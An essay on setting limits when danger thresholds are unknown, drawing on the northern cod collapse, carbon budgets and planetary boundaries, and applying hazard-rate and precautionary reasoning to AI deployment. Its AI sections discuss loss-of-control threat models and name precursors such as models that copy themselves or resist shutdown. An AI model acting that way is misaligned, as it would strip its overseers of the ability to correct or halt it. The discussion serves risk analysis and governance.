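# Setting limits when nobody can locate the danger threshold: fisheries, carbon budgets, planetary boundaries and AI deployment

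## Why some limits must be set before the threshold is known

Some activities are safe up to a point and disastrous beyond it, and the people who have to limit them often cannot say where that point lies. Fisheries managers, climate scientists, and the Earth-system scientists who study air, ice, oceans and life as one connected system have worked with this uncertainty for decades. Governments and AI companies now face a similar problem, because nobody knows how much AI deployment, or what kind, would be too much. The older fields offer ways to set limits anyway, and a long record of how those limits turned out.

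The standard cautionary tale is northern cod, the Atlantic cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador in eastern Canada. In January 1989 government scientists reported that the stock was about two-thirds the size they had estimated in 1987. To return to their target of catching roughly 16% of the fishable stock each year, they advised cutting the total allowable catch (the yearly quota for the whole stock) from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 because, according to Emery's *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992), the higher figure would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". A year later a review panel under Leslie Harris asked for an urgent further cut, and the minister refused because of the hardship it would cause. By 1992 the spawning stock (fish old enough to breed) weighed between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000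 four years earlier. On 2 July 1992 the government announced a two-year closure of the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. The closure lasted until 2024, though small inshore fisheries carried on in most of those years.

This was partly a case of a minister ignoring scientists, but the scientists did not know where the danger began either. Emery cites a federal commission's conclusion that the stock had sustained catches of 300,000 tonnes a year from 1902 to 1958, and had failed to sustain more than 600,000 in the late 1960s. Every quota of the 1980s was below 300,000 tonnes, and the stock collapsed anyway. An internal review in 1989 found that the fisheries department had overestimated the cod stock by as much as 100%. The department had relied heavily on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, and trawlers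 with good electronics keep finding fish long after fish have become scarce. Even in June 1992, a month before the closure, an international group of scientists could confirm that the stock was at or near its lowest observed level but could not identify the cause, so a government that waited to learn the cause before acting would have acted after the collapse.

### Thresholds and hysteresis

A threshold, or tipping point, is the level of a pressure beyond which a system changes sharply and is hard or impossible to bring back. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) explains how water plants keep a shallow lake clear by holding down the mud, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. The plants can therefore absorb a good deal of extra nutrients, from farm runoff for instance, with little visible effect. Once the load exceeds what they can absorb,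 algae cloud the water, the plants die for lack of light, and waves and fish stir up the bare mud, which clouds the water further.

If the farmers now cut their runoff to just below the level at which the lake turned murky, the lake stays murky because too little light gets through the water for plants to grow back. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* uses a lake model in which the nutrient load that turns a clear lake murky is much higher than the load at which a murky lake clears again. Between those two loads, the lake stays in whichever state it was already in, which is called hysteresis.

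Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, fitted a standard equation for this behaviour to 19 collapsed cod stocks. Without its term for random shocks, it reads:

dZ/dt = −Z³ + βZ + α

Here Z is the size of the stock on a rescaled axis that allows negative values. In the textbook case, α falls as fishing gets heavier, while β depends on sea temperature. The stock settles where the right-hand side equals zero. If β = 3, for example, the stock has two stable resting points, one high and one low, whenever α lies between −2 and 2. As fishing pushes α down, a healthy stock stays at the high point until α falls below −2, then drops to the low one. Easing the fishing until α is back at −1.9 does not restore the stock, which recovers only once α exceeds 2. If β is zero or negative, each value of α has a single resting point, and the stock retraces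 its path when fishing eases.

Sguotti and colleagues counted two of the 19 stocks as fully recovered, six as recovering and eleven as still depleted. The equation passed their validity checks for 16 stocks and generally fitted the data better than models without a fold. For northern cod, however, the fit oddly links heavier fishing to a larger stock, presumably because the boats stopped once the fish had gone. A good fit is consistent with hysteresis but does not prove it.

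A stock can also fail to recover because its environment has changed. Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues (2021), in *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, found that record-low fishing on Western Baltic cod from 2016 to 2018 brought no increase in spawning fish. When they divided fishing pressure by the number of young fish joining the stock each year, the pressure had not fallen, because a warming sea and a small breeding stock were producing so few young. A delayed response can also look like hysteresis. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* found that North Sea plaice, saithe and cod respond to changes in fishing only after three to five years. In all of these cases a manager sees a stock that doesn't come back, but the remedy may be to cut fishing harder, to accept a smaller fishery or to wait.

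Sharp thresholds may also be less common than the famous examples suggest. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* cites a review of 135 reported sudden shifts in fresh waters, very few of which met strict criteria, and a large meta-analysis in which ecosystems mostly changed progressively. These findings don't rule thresholds out, because short and noisy records can hide them, but a limit-setter usually cannot be sure that a threshold exists, let alone where it is.

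### Three regimes that set limits anyway

In fisheries, the limit applies to the catch, or to the share of the stock that boats may take. Ministers or international commissions set it on scientific advice, sometimes through a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that turns the latest stock estimate into a permitted catch. The danger line is the stock size below which recovery is in doubt, and it can change when scientists revise their assessment. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) explains that when Canada revised its assessment of northern cod in 2023, the stock estimates since 1983 hardly changed, but the old danger line had been roughly 40% higher than the new one. The revision put the stock outside the critical zone as far back as 2016. By 2026 the spawning stock was 2.3 times the danger line, but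 Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) warns that successive revisions have made the stock look better than the change in its actual weight would justify. In June 2026 the government raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026), over the objections of the conservation group Oceans North (2026).

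Climate policy aims to limit the total carbon dioxide that people emit. Scientists calculate a carbon budget, which is how much more people can emit with a stated probability of keeping warming below a chosen level. Governments choose the level, as they did in the Paris Agreement of 2015, and each sets its own targets. The feared thresholds include the point at which the loss of the great ice sheets becomes irreversible.

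Planetary boundaries are the loosest of the three, since no authority sets or enforces them all. A group of scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed them in 2009 as limits on human pressure on nine Earth-system processes, and placed each limit at the cautious end of the range where they thought the danger lay. They feared that too much pressure would push the planet out of the fairly stable conditions in which farming and cities developed.

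### The precautionary principle and the precautionary approach

All three regimes draw on an idea in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. People usually call this the precautionary principle, though the term in the text is "precautionary approach". The claim is modest, because it removes one excuse for delay but leaves open what anyone must do. A stronger version came out of a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, where scientists, lawyers and activists agreed that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets the two wordings side by side. Many arguments about precaution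 arise because people have different versions in mind.

The strong version was unworkable for fisheries, since all fishing affects the sea and nobody can prove a fishery harmless before it opens. In June 1995 the Swedish government and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) convened experts in Lysekil, Sweden, to write a workable version. FAO's *Precautionary approach to capture fisheries* (1995) sets rules for the burden of proof. Managers may not assume that the effects of fishing are negligible until someone proves otherwise, but they need not forbid all fishing until every possible effect has been shown to be negligible. They must review and authorise every fishery in advance and have a plan for monitoring its effects, with interim measures until the plan is ready. How much evidence they demand should depend on the risk to the resource, and they may also weigh the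 expected benefits.

The FAO's approach is weaker than the strong form of the precautionary principle because it lets fishing continue while evidence is gathered, but it asks for more than the wording of the Rio Declaration does. Where the effect of fishing is uncertain, managers should give priority to the stock's productive capacity and avoid changes that people could not reverse. Corrective measures should work within two or three decades, a standard that the 32-year cod closure missed. The National Academies' *Excerpts from the Food and Agriculture Organization Report Precautionary Approach to Fisheries* describes concern about reversibility as a major stimulus for the whole approach. These details matter because the word "precautionary" alone commits nobody to much. Emery, for example, describes the minister's 1989 quota for northern cod, nearly twice what scientists had advised, as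 "a precautionary measure".

### What there is to limit in AI

A fishing quota limits tonnes of fish, but a limit on AI deployment could apply to at least four things. A regulator or company might restrict which models (the trained systems behind products such as chatbots) reach the public, how widely people use them, or how much a model may do without anyone checking each step, such as running code or spending money. It might also restrict a company's use of a new model to build the next one.

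External deployment makes an AI model available to customers or the public, while internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, especially to build the next one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models often run with fewer safeguards and wider powers. Companies use versions that comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

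A limit on releases alone would therefore miss a lot. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. A proposed US federal law could be enforced only against systems that a company releases. California and New York cover internal use, but neither state defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duties apply. Customers, journalists and rival firms notice an external release, but outsiders learn about internal use mostly from what the company chooses to disclose.

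### The thresholds people fear

The fear most closely tied to internal deployment is that AI research will run without people. A model would do the research that produces a better model, which would do the next round faster, until capabilities outran anyone's ability to test them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or, if AI begins to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically. Companies are aiming for some of this. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of having "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

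*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Researchers look for precursors such as models that copy themselves or resist shutdown. The evidence is changing quickly. In early 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the International AI Safety Report had judged AI systems not yet capable of causing loss of control. By August, the Singapore Consensus described highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern, based on some early signs. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes.

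Mass misuse would occur if a widely available model gave many people the means to do great harm. The usual example is biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The companies acted without knowing where the danger threshold was, which is close to what the FAO's experts had asked fisheries managers to do.

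Of the fears about AI, irreversible social dependence most resembles a lake that stays murky after pollution is reduced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation could keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but have no workable way to do without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises a similar worry about markets and armed forces, where anyone who gives up AI loses to a rival who keeps it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over economies and states through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

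Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to put a number on this last threshold. In their model, people learn only by practising, learn more slowly the less they already know, and forget what they hand over to AI. Once skill is close to zero, removing the AI barely helps, because too little skill remains to build on. In their simulations, human skill collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. According to their own table, GPT-4 had passed that mark in March 2023. The collapse is a long-run result, so its absence so far does not refute the model, but the supporting data are thin. Their main test uses school mathematics scores and the spread of the internet from 2003 to 2022, almost entirely before the chatbots to which the threshold is meant to apply. The result that skill barely recovers also follows largely from the assumption that people learn more slowly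 the less they know.

Nobody has observed any of these four thresholds being crossed. Fisheries scientists can debate which equation fits the dozens of collapses they have to study, while AI researchers have only precursors, laboratory tests and models. There is also doubt about whether a single threshold exists. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slide that needs no single point of no return, while *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for their shared assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If harm builds slowly and stays reversible, regulators can watch and correct it, but they may learn little from watching if it later becomes irreversible.

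Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Waiting can be the harder error to correct. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI with an epidemic, where closing borders helps most before anyone has good data and much less once the disease has spread. On that view, a strong measure may no longer work by the time there is good evidence for it.

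## How risky the next step is when the threshold could be anywhere

A regulator who has to act before the evidence is in can still ask how likely the next increase is to cross the threshold. Let T stand for the threshold. Nobody knows its value, but the regulator can write down F(x), the probability that T is no higher than x. Statisticians call such a belief, held before any experience with the activity, a prior. If the activity has already reached x, and crossing the threshold would have done visible harm at once, then T must lie above x. The chance that a further increase of size d crosses it is

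(F(x + d) − F(x)) / (1 − F(x))

The formula divides the probability that T lies within the next step by the probability that it lies anywhere above x. Suppose T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 (a uniform prior). If an activity has safely reached 40, T must lie in the remaining 60 units. A step to 50 covers 10 of them, so the risk of crossing T is 1 in 6. At 80, only 20 units remain, so a step to 90 carries a risk of 1 in 2.

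That increase comes from the uniform prior, which assumes that T cannot exceed 100. Under an exponential prior, the chance that T exceeds a given value shrinks by the same proportion with every unit, so the risk of a step never changes. A heavy-tailed prior gives very high values substantial probability, so the risk falls with each step. The table compares three priors that all give T an even chance of lying below 50. The chance that T exceeds x halves every 50 units under the exponential prior and is 50/(50 + x) under the heavy-tailed one.

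| Step | Uniform | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 40 to 50 | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 50% | 13% | 7% |

A safe record so far is therefore a reason for more caution under the uniform prior, less caution under the heavy-tailed prior, and no change under the exponential. The record does little to show which prior is right, because the chance of reaching 40 unharmed was similar under all three (60% under the uniform prior, 57% under the exponential and 56% under the heavy-tailed).

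Survival is good news about T, which can mislead. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, build this into their model of environmental decisions and call it a "pseudo-learning effect". Under the uniform prior, safely reaching 40 raises the average estimate of T from 50 to 70. But the activity has also moved up by 40, so the average distance left to T has shrunk from 50 to 30.

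Taking smaller steps doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. Ten steps of 1 from 40 to 50 carry the same total risk as one step of 10, because in both cases the risk is that T lies between 40 and 50. The heavy-tailed prior is also less reassuring if an activity grows by multiples, as the computing power behind new AI models tends to. Under that prior, doubling from 40 to 80 carries a risk of 31%, and doubling again to 160 carries a risk of 38%.

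### Holding at the known-safe level

If harm shows at once, keeping an activity at x adds no risk, since T is already known to lie above x. To decide whether to stop there, a planner compares the gain from a little more activity with the hazard rate multiplied by the damage. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of increase, that the next small increase crosses the threshold. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel first obtained this result in 1994, and Liski and Salanié (2026) prove a general version in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*.

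For the uniform prior, the hazard rate is 1/(100 − x). Suppose each extra unit of activity brings a benefit of 2 and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100. Expansion is worthwhile as long as 100/(100 − x) is less than 2, so a planner who starts from zero should stop at 50. A second planner who inherits an activity that is already at 70 and has done no harm should not expand, but has no reason to cut back to 50 either, because the levels between 50 and 70 have already proved safe. Tsur and Zemel showed that the best policy is to stay put across a range of levels. This range extends up to the level at which the activity would be too large even without any catastrophe, for instance because of ordinary pollution damage.

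This is the best theoretical support for treating the highest level already shown to be safe as a provisional limit. The drawback is that a planner who stays at that level learns nothing more about where T is. The approach also assumes that T does not move. Northern cod showed that a past record of safety does not protect a stock that has since shrunk.

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) uses a numerical model of the climate and the economy in which a policymaker learns in this immediate way, updating the estimate of the threshold each period after seeing how the climate responds. The possibility of tipping raised the best carbon tax by an amount that grew over time. It also lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C, but the best policy still allowed much further warming.

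### When the harm arrives late

Most of the feared thresholds can be crossed without anyone noticing at the time. An ice sheet, for example, can take centuries to melt after the warming that doomed it. Suppose an activity is now at 40, but only levels up to 20 have lasted long enough to be confirmed safe. Under the uniform prior, T could be anywhere from 20 to 100, and 20 of those 80 units lie below 40, so there is a 1 in 4 chance that the activity has already crossed the threshold.

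Liski and Salanié call this probability the "legacy of the past". It falls with time if nothing happens, at a rate that depends on the delay. Say the activity jumped from 20 to 40 today, and harm follows a crossing after an average of five years, with the same chance of arriving in every year. After t quiet years the legacy is

0.25e^(−t/5) / (0.75 + 0.25e^(−t/5))

which comes to 11% after five years and 4% after ten. If the average delay is twenty years instead, five quiet years only bring it down to 21%. So a level counts as known-safe only once an activity has stayed there for several times the likely delay, and an activity that grows quickly never builds up such a record.

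How a planner should respond to a large legacy depends on whether reducing activity would limit the damage from a collapse. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater who hears the ice crack and can get closer to shore before it breaks. If reducing activity would limit the damage greatly, the planner should cut back sharply, wait, and return to the old level, but no higher, once enough time has passed without a collapse. In their simulated epidemic, the planner starts with a complete lockdown, which lasts longer the more likely it is that a collapse of the health system is already on its way.

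If cutting back would barely reduce the damage, the model implies that a planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably coming anyway should do more of the activity and enjoy the proceeds while they last. In one simple version with a carbon budget, a legacy above a critical value makes it best to emit at the maximum rate forever, which guarantees the catastrophe. The mathematics is sound, but it relies on the assumption that nothing can stop a catastrophe once it has been triggered. The argument that the AI race is already lost, so one may as well profit from it, depends on the same assumption. If there is any chance of averting the harm after the threshold is crossed, cutting back is worth more than the model implies.

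Another kind of delay leaves that chance. Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, model a danger that builds up while the activity goes on. In their climate example, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) describes it, warmer temperatures cause environmental stress to accumulate, and the stress can set off a catastrophe even after the temperature has stopped rising. Similarly, a bath with a partly blocked drain keeps filling if the tap is left as it is, but turning the tap down in time stops the water rising. Standard models tend to make an eventual catastrophe either certain or impossible, but in this one its probability can be anywhere in between, depending on policy. Holding the activity at its current level is then no longer safe in itself, and how far to cut it depends on how fast the stress builds.

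Monitoring can also fail. Tankov (2025) studies a planner who has an uncertain carbon budget and only noisy measurements of whether tipping has begun. In that model, the best response to these measurements is to alternate between strict and lax policy as the perceived danger rises and falls, which would make a government look indecisive.

### Whether a warning comes first

This uncertainty would matter less if systems showed warning signs before they tipped, and there is a good theoretical reason to think that some do. As a system nears a threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. The system is like a ball in a bowl. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push, and at the threshold the bowl is flat, so the ball does not roll back.

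Researchers usually look for this with a simple equation:

yₙ₊₁ = φyₙ + eₙ

Here yₙ is the system's distance from its resting point at measurement n, eₙ is a random shock, and φ is the share of a disturbance that survives until the next measurement. After three measurements, an eighth of a disturbance is left if φ is 0.5, and nearly three-quarters if φ is 0.9. At the higher value, the shocks add up to larger swings. A rising φ and growing swings are the standard early-warning signals.

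The signal tends to come late because recovery slows mostly near the threshold. In the equation for cod stocks given earlier, with β = 3, a healthy stock returns to its resting point at a rate of 6 when α = 0 and zero at the threshold, where α = −2. Halfway there, at α = −1, the rate is still about 4.

In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list four conditions the method needs. The system must drift slowly through a threshold at which a stable state becomes unstable. The random shocks must be small and simple, the data must be good and frequent, and the pressure on the system must change slowly and in a consistent direction. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets them.

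Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested whether extending the trend in the same signals can predict a tipping date. A 2023 forecast had used this approach to predict that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, would tip around the middle of this century. They simulated 10,000 records from a system that cannot tip and ran three forecasting methods on them. The method behind the 2023 forecast gave a tipping date every time, another did so about three-quarters of the time, and the third about half the time. Even when the simulated system did have a threshold, modest changes in the noise or the trend made the predicted dates too early or too late. They concluded that historical data cannot reliably date the tipping of any major part of the Earth system,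 even one that is approaching a threshold.

Their argument is against predicting dates, and it leaves room for warnings of a general loss of stability. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, is more doubtful about such warnings. When the pressure rises quickly, as greenhouse gases do now, the system lags behind it, and the slowing down may become detectable only long after the point of no return. Lohmann also points out that in several climate models the strength of the Atlantic circulation shows no warning before the circulation collapses. Even a genuine signal doesn't show how large the change will be, since a minor reorganisation and a major collapse can look the same in advance.

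Warning signs have sometimes appeared before a shift. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* finds that the climate of eastern Africa began to flicker between wet and dry more than a thousand years before it shifted, with extreme episodes that lasted 20 to 80 years each. But that shift was slow, and the researchers who found the flicker knew where to look for it. The review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* notes that these methods require long, detailed and unbroken records, which many parts of the climate lack. The methods are even harder to apply to AI, because developers replace their models within months, so nobody has a long record of one system fluctuating around a steady state, and the pressure on it builds quickly. The precursors that AI researchers look for, such as a model that resists shutdown, are a different sort of evidence, and researchers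 have no general theory for estimating from them how far away the threshold is.

Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if a measure costs nothing and would help in the event of tipping, a government should take it without waiting for a warning. Warnings are useful for deciding on expensive measures, where the consequences of a false alarm matter as well as those of a missed warning. For AI, this means that cheap safeguards shouldn't have to wait for a better detector.

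### Caps and prices

So far we have assumed that the regulator sets the level of the activity directly. It could instead tax each unit and let companies choose how much to do. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), for a regulator who doesn't know how much companies stand to gain from the activity. A cap makes the amount certain, whereas under a tax companies do more the larger their gains turn out to be.

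In the simplest version, the advantage of the tax over the cap is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the companies' gains, c is how steeply the gain from an extra unit falls as the activity grows, and b is how steeply the damage from an extra unit rises. The cap does better whenever b is larger than c. If everyone knew that disaster began at exactly 50, an extra unit would do nothing at 49 and ruin everything at 50. No sensible regulator would then let the amount float.

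Uncertainty about where the threshold lies undoes much of this. Under the uniform prior, an activity that has safely reached 40 and now goes to x causes an expected loss of (x − 40)/60 of the full damage. This loss rises linearly with x, so each extra unit adds the same expected damage, b is zero, and Weitzman's formula favours the tax. The damage still occurs suddenly at the threshold, but averaging over the threshold's possible locations makes the expected damage rise steadily. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* makes the general point that how a threshold should affect management can depend greatly on how uncertain the manager is about its value. The case for a cap is strongest when scientists can confine T to a narrow range, and AI regulators lack the information to do that.

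I would be too quick, though, to conclude that a tax is better for AI.

Weitzman's comparison covers a single period, but a threshold stays dangerous year after year, and the risk of crossing it depends on the highest level the activity ever reaches. If the activity starts at 40, holding it steady at 50 carries a 1 in 6 risk. A tax that keeps it at 50 on average but lets it swing between 45 and 55 raises that risk to 1 in 4, and the years at 45 don't reduce it. Setting the right tax also requires multiplying the hazard rate by the damage, and nobody can credibly estimate either for loss of control over AI. A regulator setting a cap must judge the hazard too, but can at least start from a level that has already proved safe. Both instruments depend on politics, and Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that doubt about a threshold makes people less willing to cooperate in avoiding it.

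### Driving in fog

This model closely matches an analogy for AI development by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in which a car is travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon and the driver has no idea where the edge is. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the race towards more powerful systems, Häggström objected that this was like braking to 50 km/h. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the figure to 85 km/h after Amodei offered a 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps to improve its successors. He concludes that the car needs to stop in either case.

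Häggström's main point holds in the model. The risk depends on how far the car goes, not on its speed. Driving at 50 instead of 90 delays reaching the edge but doesn't prevent it if the driver keeps going.

Slowing down does help a driver who can see the edge in time to brake. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so going from 90 to 50 shortens it by about two-thirds, and going from 90 to 85 by about a tenth. In very thick fog, even 50 is far too fast. For AI, seeing the edge would mean having tests that reveal a danger before the threshold, and braking would mean being able to halt a project that fails one. Early-warning signals have a poor record, which is a reason not to count on such tests.

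A slower driver might also use the extra time to survey the ground, which in the model means narrowing F, or to see the results of earlier steps. Waiting reveals less when harm takes longer to appear. Suppose the chance of an unseen crossing is 1 in 4. If harm takes two weeks on average to appear, two weeks without visible harm lower that chance to 11%, but if it takes five years on average, the same two weeks barely change it.

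If neither looking ahead nor waiting helps, the driver can only go on or stop. By the stopping rule from Tsur and Zemel's result, going on makes sense only if the gain exceeds the hazard multiplied by the loss. Häggström (2025) gives a numerical example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. People who want AI development to continue would answer that it offers far more than five minutes, including cures for diseases. The rule allows for that answer, since a larger gain justifies a larger hazard. It also allows for the belief that the canyon is probably hundreds of kilometres away. Most of the disagreement is about the gain and the prior, both of which the fog picture leaves out. But when everyone's life is at stake, the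 hazard has to be very small to justify going on, and a driver who admits to having no idea where the edge is can hardly claim that the hazard is that small.

Stopping the car means holding the activity at its present level, which is a smaller demand than switching existing systems off. The hold has to cover whichever activity is still advancing, so a company that halts public releases but keeps using each new model to build the next has not stopped. If danger builds up under a constant load, as in Crépin and Nævdal's model, or if the threshold itself is moving closer, the activity has to be reduced.

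## Choosing what to measure and limit

To hold an activity at its present level, a regulator needs a quantity to measure. Nobody can measure the risk of collapse directly, so the regulator limits a control variable, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. Even a cautious limit protects very little if it is set on the wrong quantity.

A good control variable meets four conditions. It causes the harm or moves closely with whatever does. People can measure it early enough to act on the result. The regulator has the power to change it. The people under the limit can't easily improve the number without reducing the danger.

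Fisheries managers have had trouble with each of these. The trawler catch rates that Canadian scientists relied on for northern cod stayed high as the stock shrank. Counts of spawning fish are closer to what matters, but they take years to reflect a loss of young cod. Sea temperature strongly affects cod and buoys can measure it, but managers cannot control it. When managers limit the days boats spend at sea, owners fit bigger engines and better sonar. When managers limit the weight of fish landed, crews may throw small fish back dead to leave room for more valuable ones, so landings stay within the quota while total deaths exceed it.

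The economist Charles Goodhart described this last problem in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Days at sea, for example, track the catch well until someone rations them. Every owner then has a reason to catch more per day, so the old relation between days and catch no longer holds.

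### Nine processes and their control variables

The planetary boundaries framework tries to choose control variables for a whole system. Scientists quantify each of its nine processes with one or two control variables (Arcadia Foundation, *Planetary Health Check 2025*, 2025). They call the range where danger may begin the zone of uncertainty, and they place the boundary at its cautious end and a high-risk line at its far end. The "safe operating space" lies below the boundary. Risk increases between the two lines and is high beyond the second.

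The boundary values in the table come from *Earth beyond six of nine Planetary Boundaries* (Richardson et al., 2023). The last column follows the 2026 edition of the Planetary Health Check, a yearly report from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) summarises that edition.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary in 2023 | Zone in 2026 |
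|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air; extra heat trapped | 350 ppm; 1 watt per square metre | High risk |
| Life on Earth (biosphere integrity) | Extinctions; share of natural plant growth that people take | 10 a year per million species; 10% | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | Phosphorus reaching the sea; nitrogen that people add to the land | 11 and 62 million tonnes a year | High risk |
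| Novel entities | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing | 0% | High risk |
| Land use | Forest remaining, as a share of the original | 75% | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater | Share of land with unusual river flow; with unusual soil moisture | 10.2%; 11.1% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Availability of the mineral that corals and shellfish build with | 80% of the pre-industrial level | Increasing risk |
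| Ozone layer | Thickness of the layer | 5% below the pre-industrial level | Safe |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the two hemispheres | 0.1 on the standard scale | Safe |

Unlike the other planetary boundaries, the one for novel entities (mainly synthetic chemicals and plastics) has as its control variable the share of substances that companies release without adequate testing. It uses this share because nobody can estimate a safe amount for thousands of chemicals with different effects. A comparable measure for AI would be the share of models in use that nobody has tested adequately. Any such measure depends heavily on who decides what counts as adequate testing.

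Carbon dioxide shows how the scheme works. Before industrialisation, the air held about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, or 280 molecules in every million molecules of dry air. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 350 ppm, partly because the planet was largely free of ice in the distant past until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. The danger zone therefore ran from 350 to 550 ppm. The 2015 update kept the boundary at 350 but lowered the top of the zone to 450.

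Atmospheric carbon dioxide reached 423 ppm in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, and Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives 426 ppm for 2026. The 2026 level is 76% of the way through the zone between the boundary and the high-risk line. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in that zone, and no observation so far ruled out any part of it, the chance that people have already crossed it would be 76%. The framework doesn't attach probabilities to the zone, so this figure is only an illustration. The ice sheets' survival so far is weak reassurance, since they take centuries to respond.

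The second control variable for climate is radiative forcing, the extra heat trapped near the Earth's surface, which also includes the effect of methane and other greenhouse gases. Globaïa puts it at 3.1 watts per square metre, more than three times the boundary of 1 and about twice the high-risk line of 1.5. This places the climate deep in the high-risk zone, while the first variable places it in the zone of increasing risk. The assessment uses the worse result.

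The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air does well on most of the four tests. Its link to warming follows from physics, stations have measured it continuously since 1958, and no government can fake it. But nobody controls it directly, so climate policy uses a carbon budget to limit emissions, which governments do control. Governments can misreport emissions, so each measure makes up for a weakness in the other.

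### A count that depends on the measure

In 2009 Rockström and colleagues could quantify seven of the nine boundaries, and judged that people had crossed three: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* traces the later counts. The 2015 update counted four crossed boundaries, adding land use and treating nitrogen and phosphorus as one nutrient boundary. In 2023 scientists quantified all nine for the first time and found six crossed. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), the count is still seven in the 2026 report, all at their highest recorded levels. Only aerosols and the ozone layer, which is recovering, have improved over the past decade.

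Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* warns against reading the rise from three to seven as a record of how quickly the planet has got worse. Each edition rescales its readings by its own definitions, so a reading can change because the science has changed. For freshwater, the control variable in 2009 was the volume of water that people use up each year, which at about 2,600 cubic kilometres was well below the boundary of 4,000. Richardson and colleagues replaced it with a measure closer to the harm, the share of land where river flow or soil moisture has left its normal range. By that measure, people had crossed the boundary early in the twentieth century, long before the first assessment.

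Global averages can also hide harm. The control variable for aerosols compares haze over the two hemispheres, and We Don't Have Time notes that a safe global reading can mask unsafe levels in some regions. Similarly, a low average level of AI use could hide heavy reliance in one army or one power grid.

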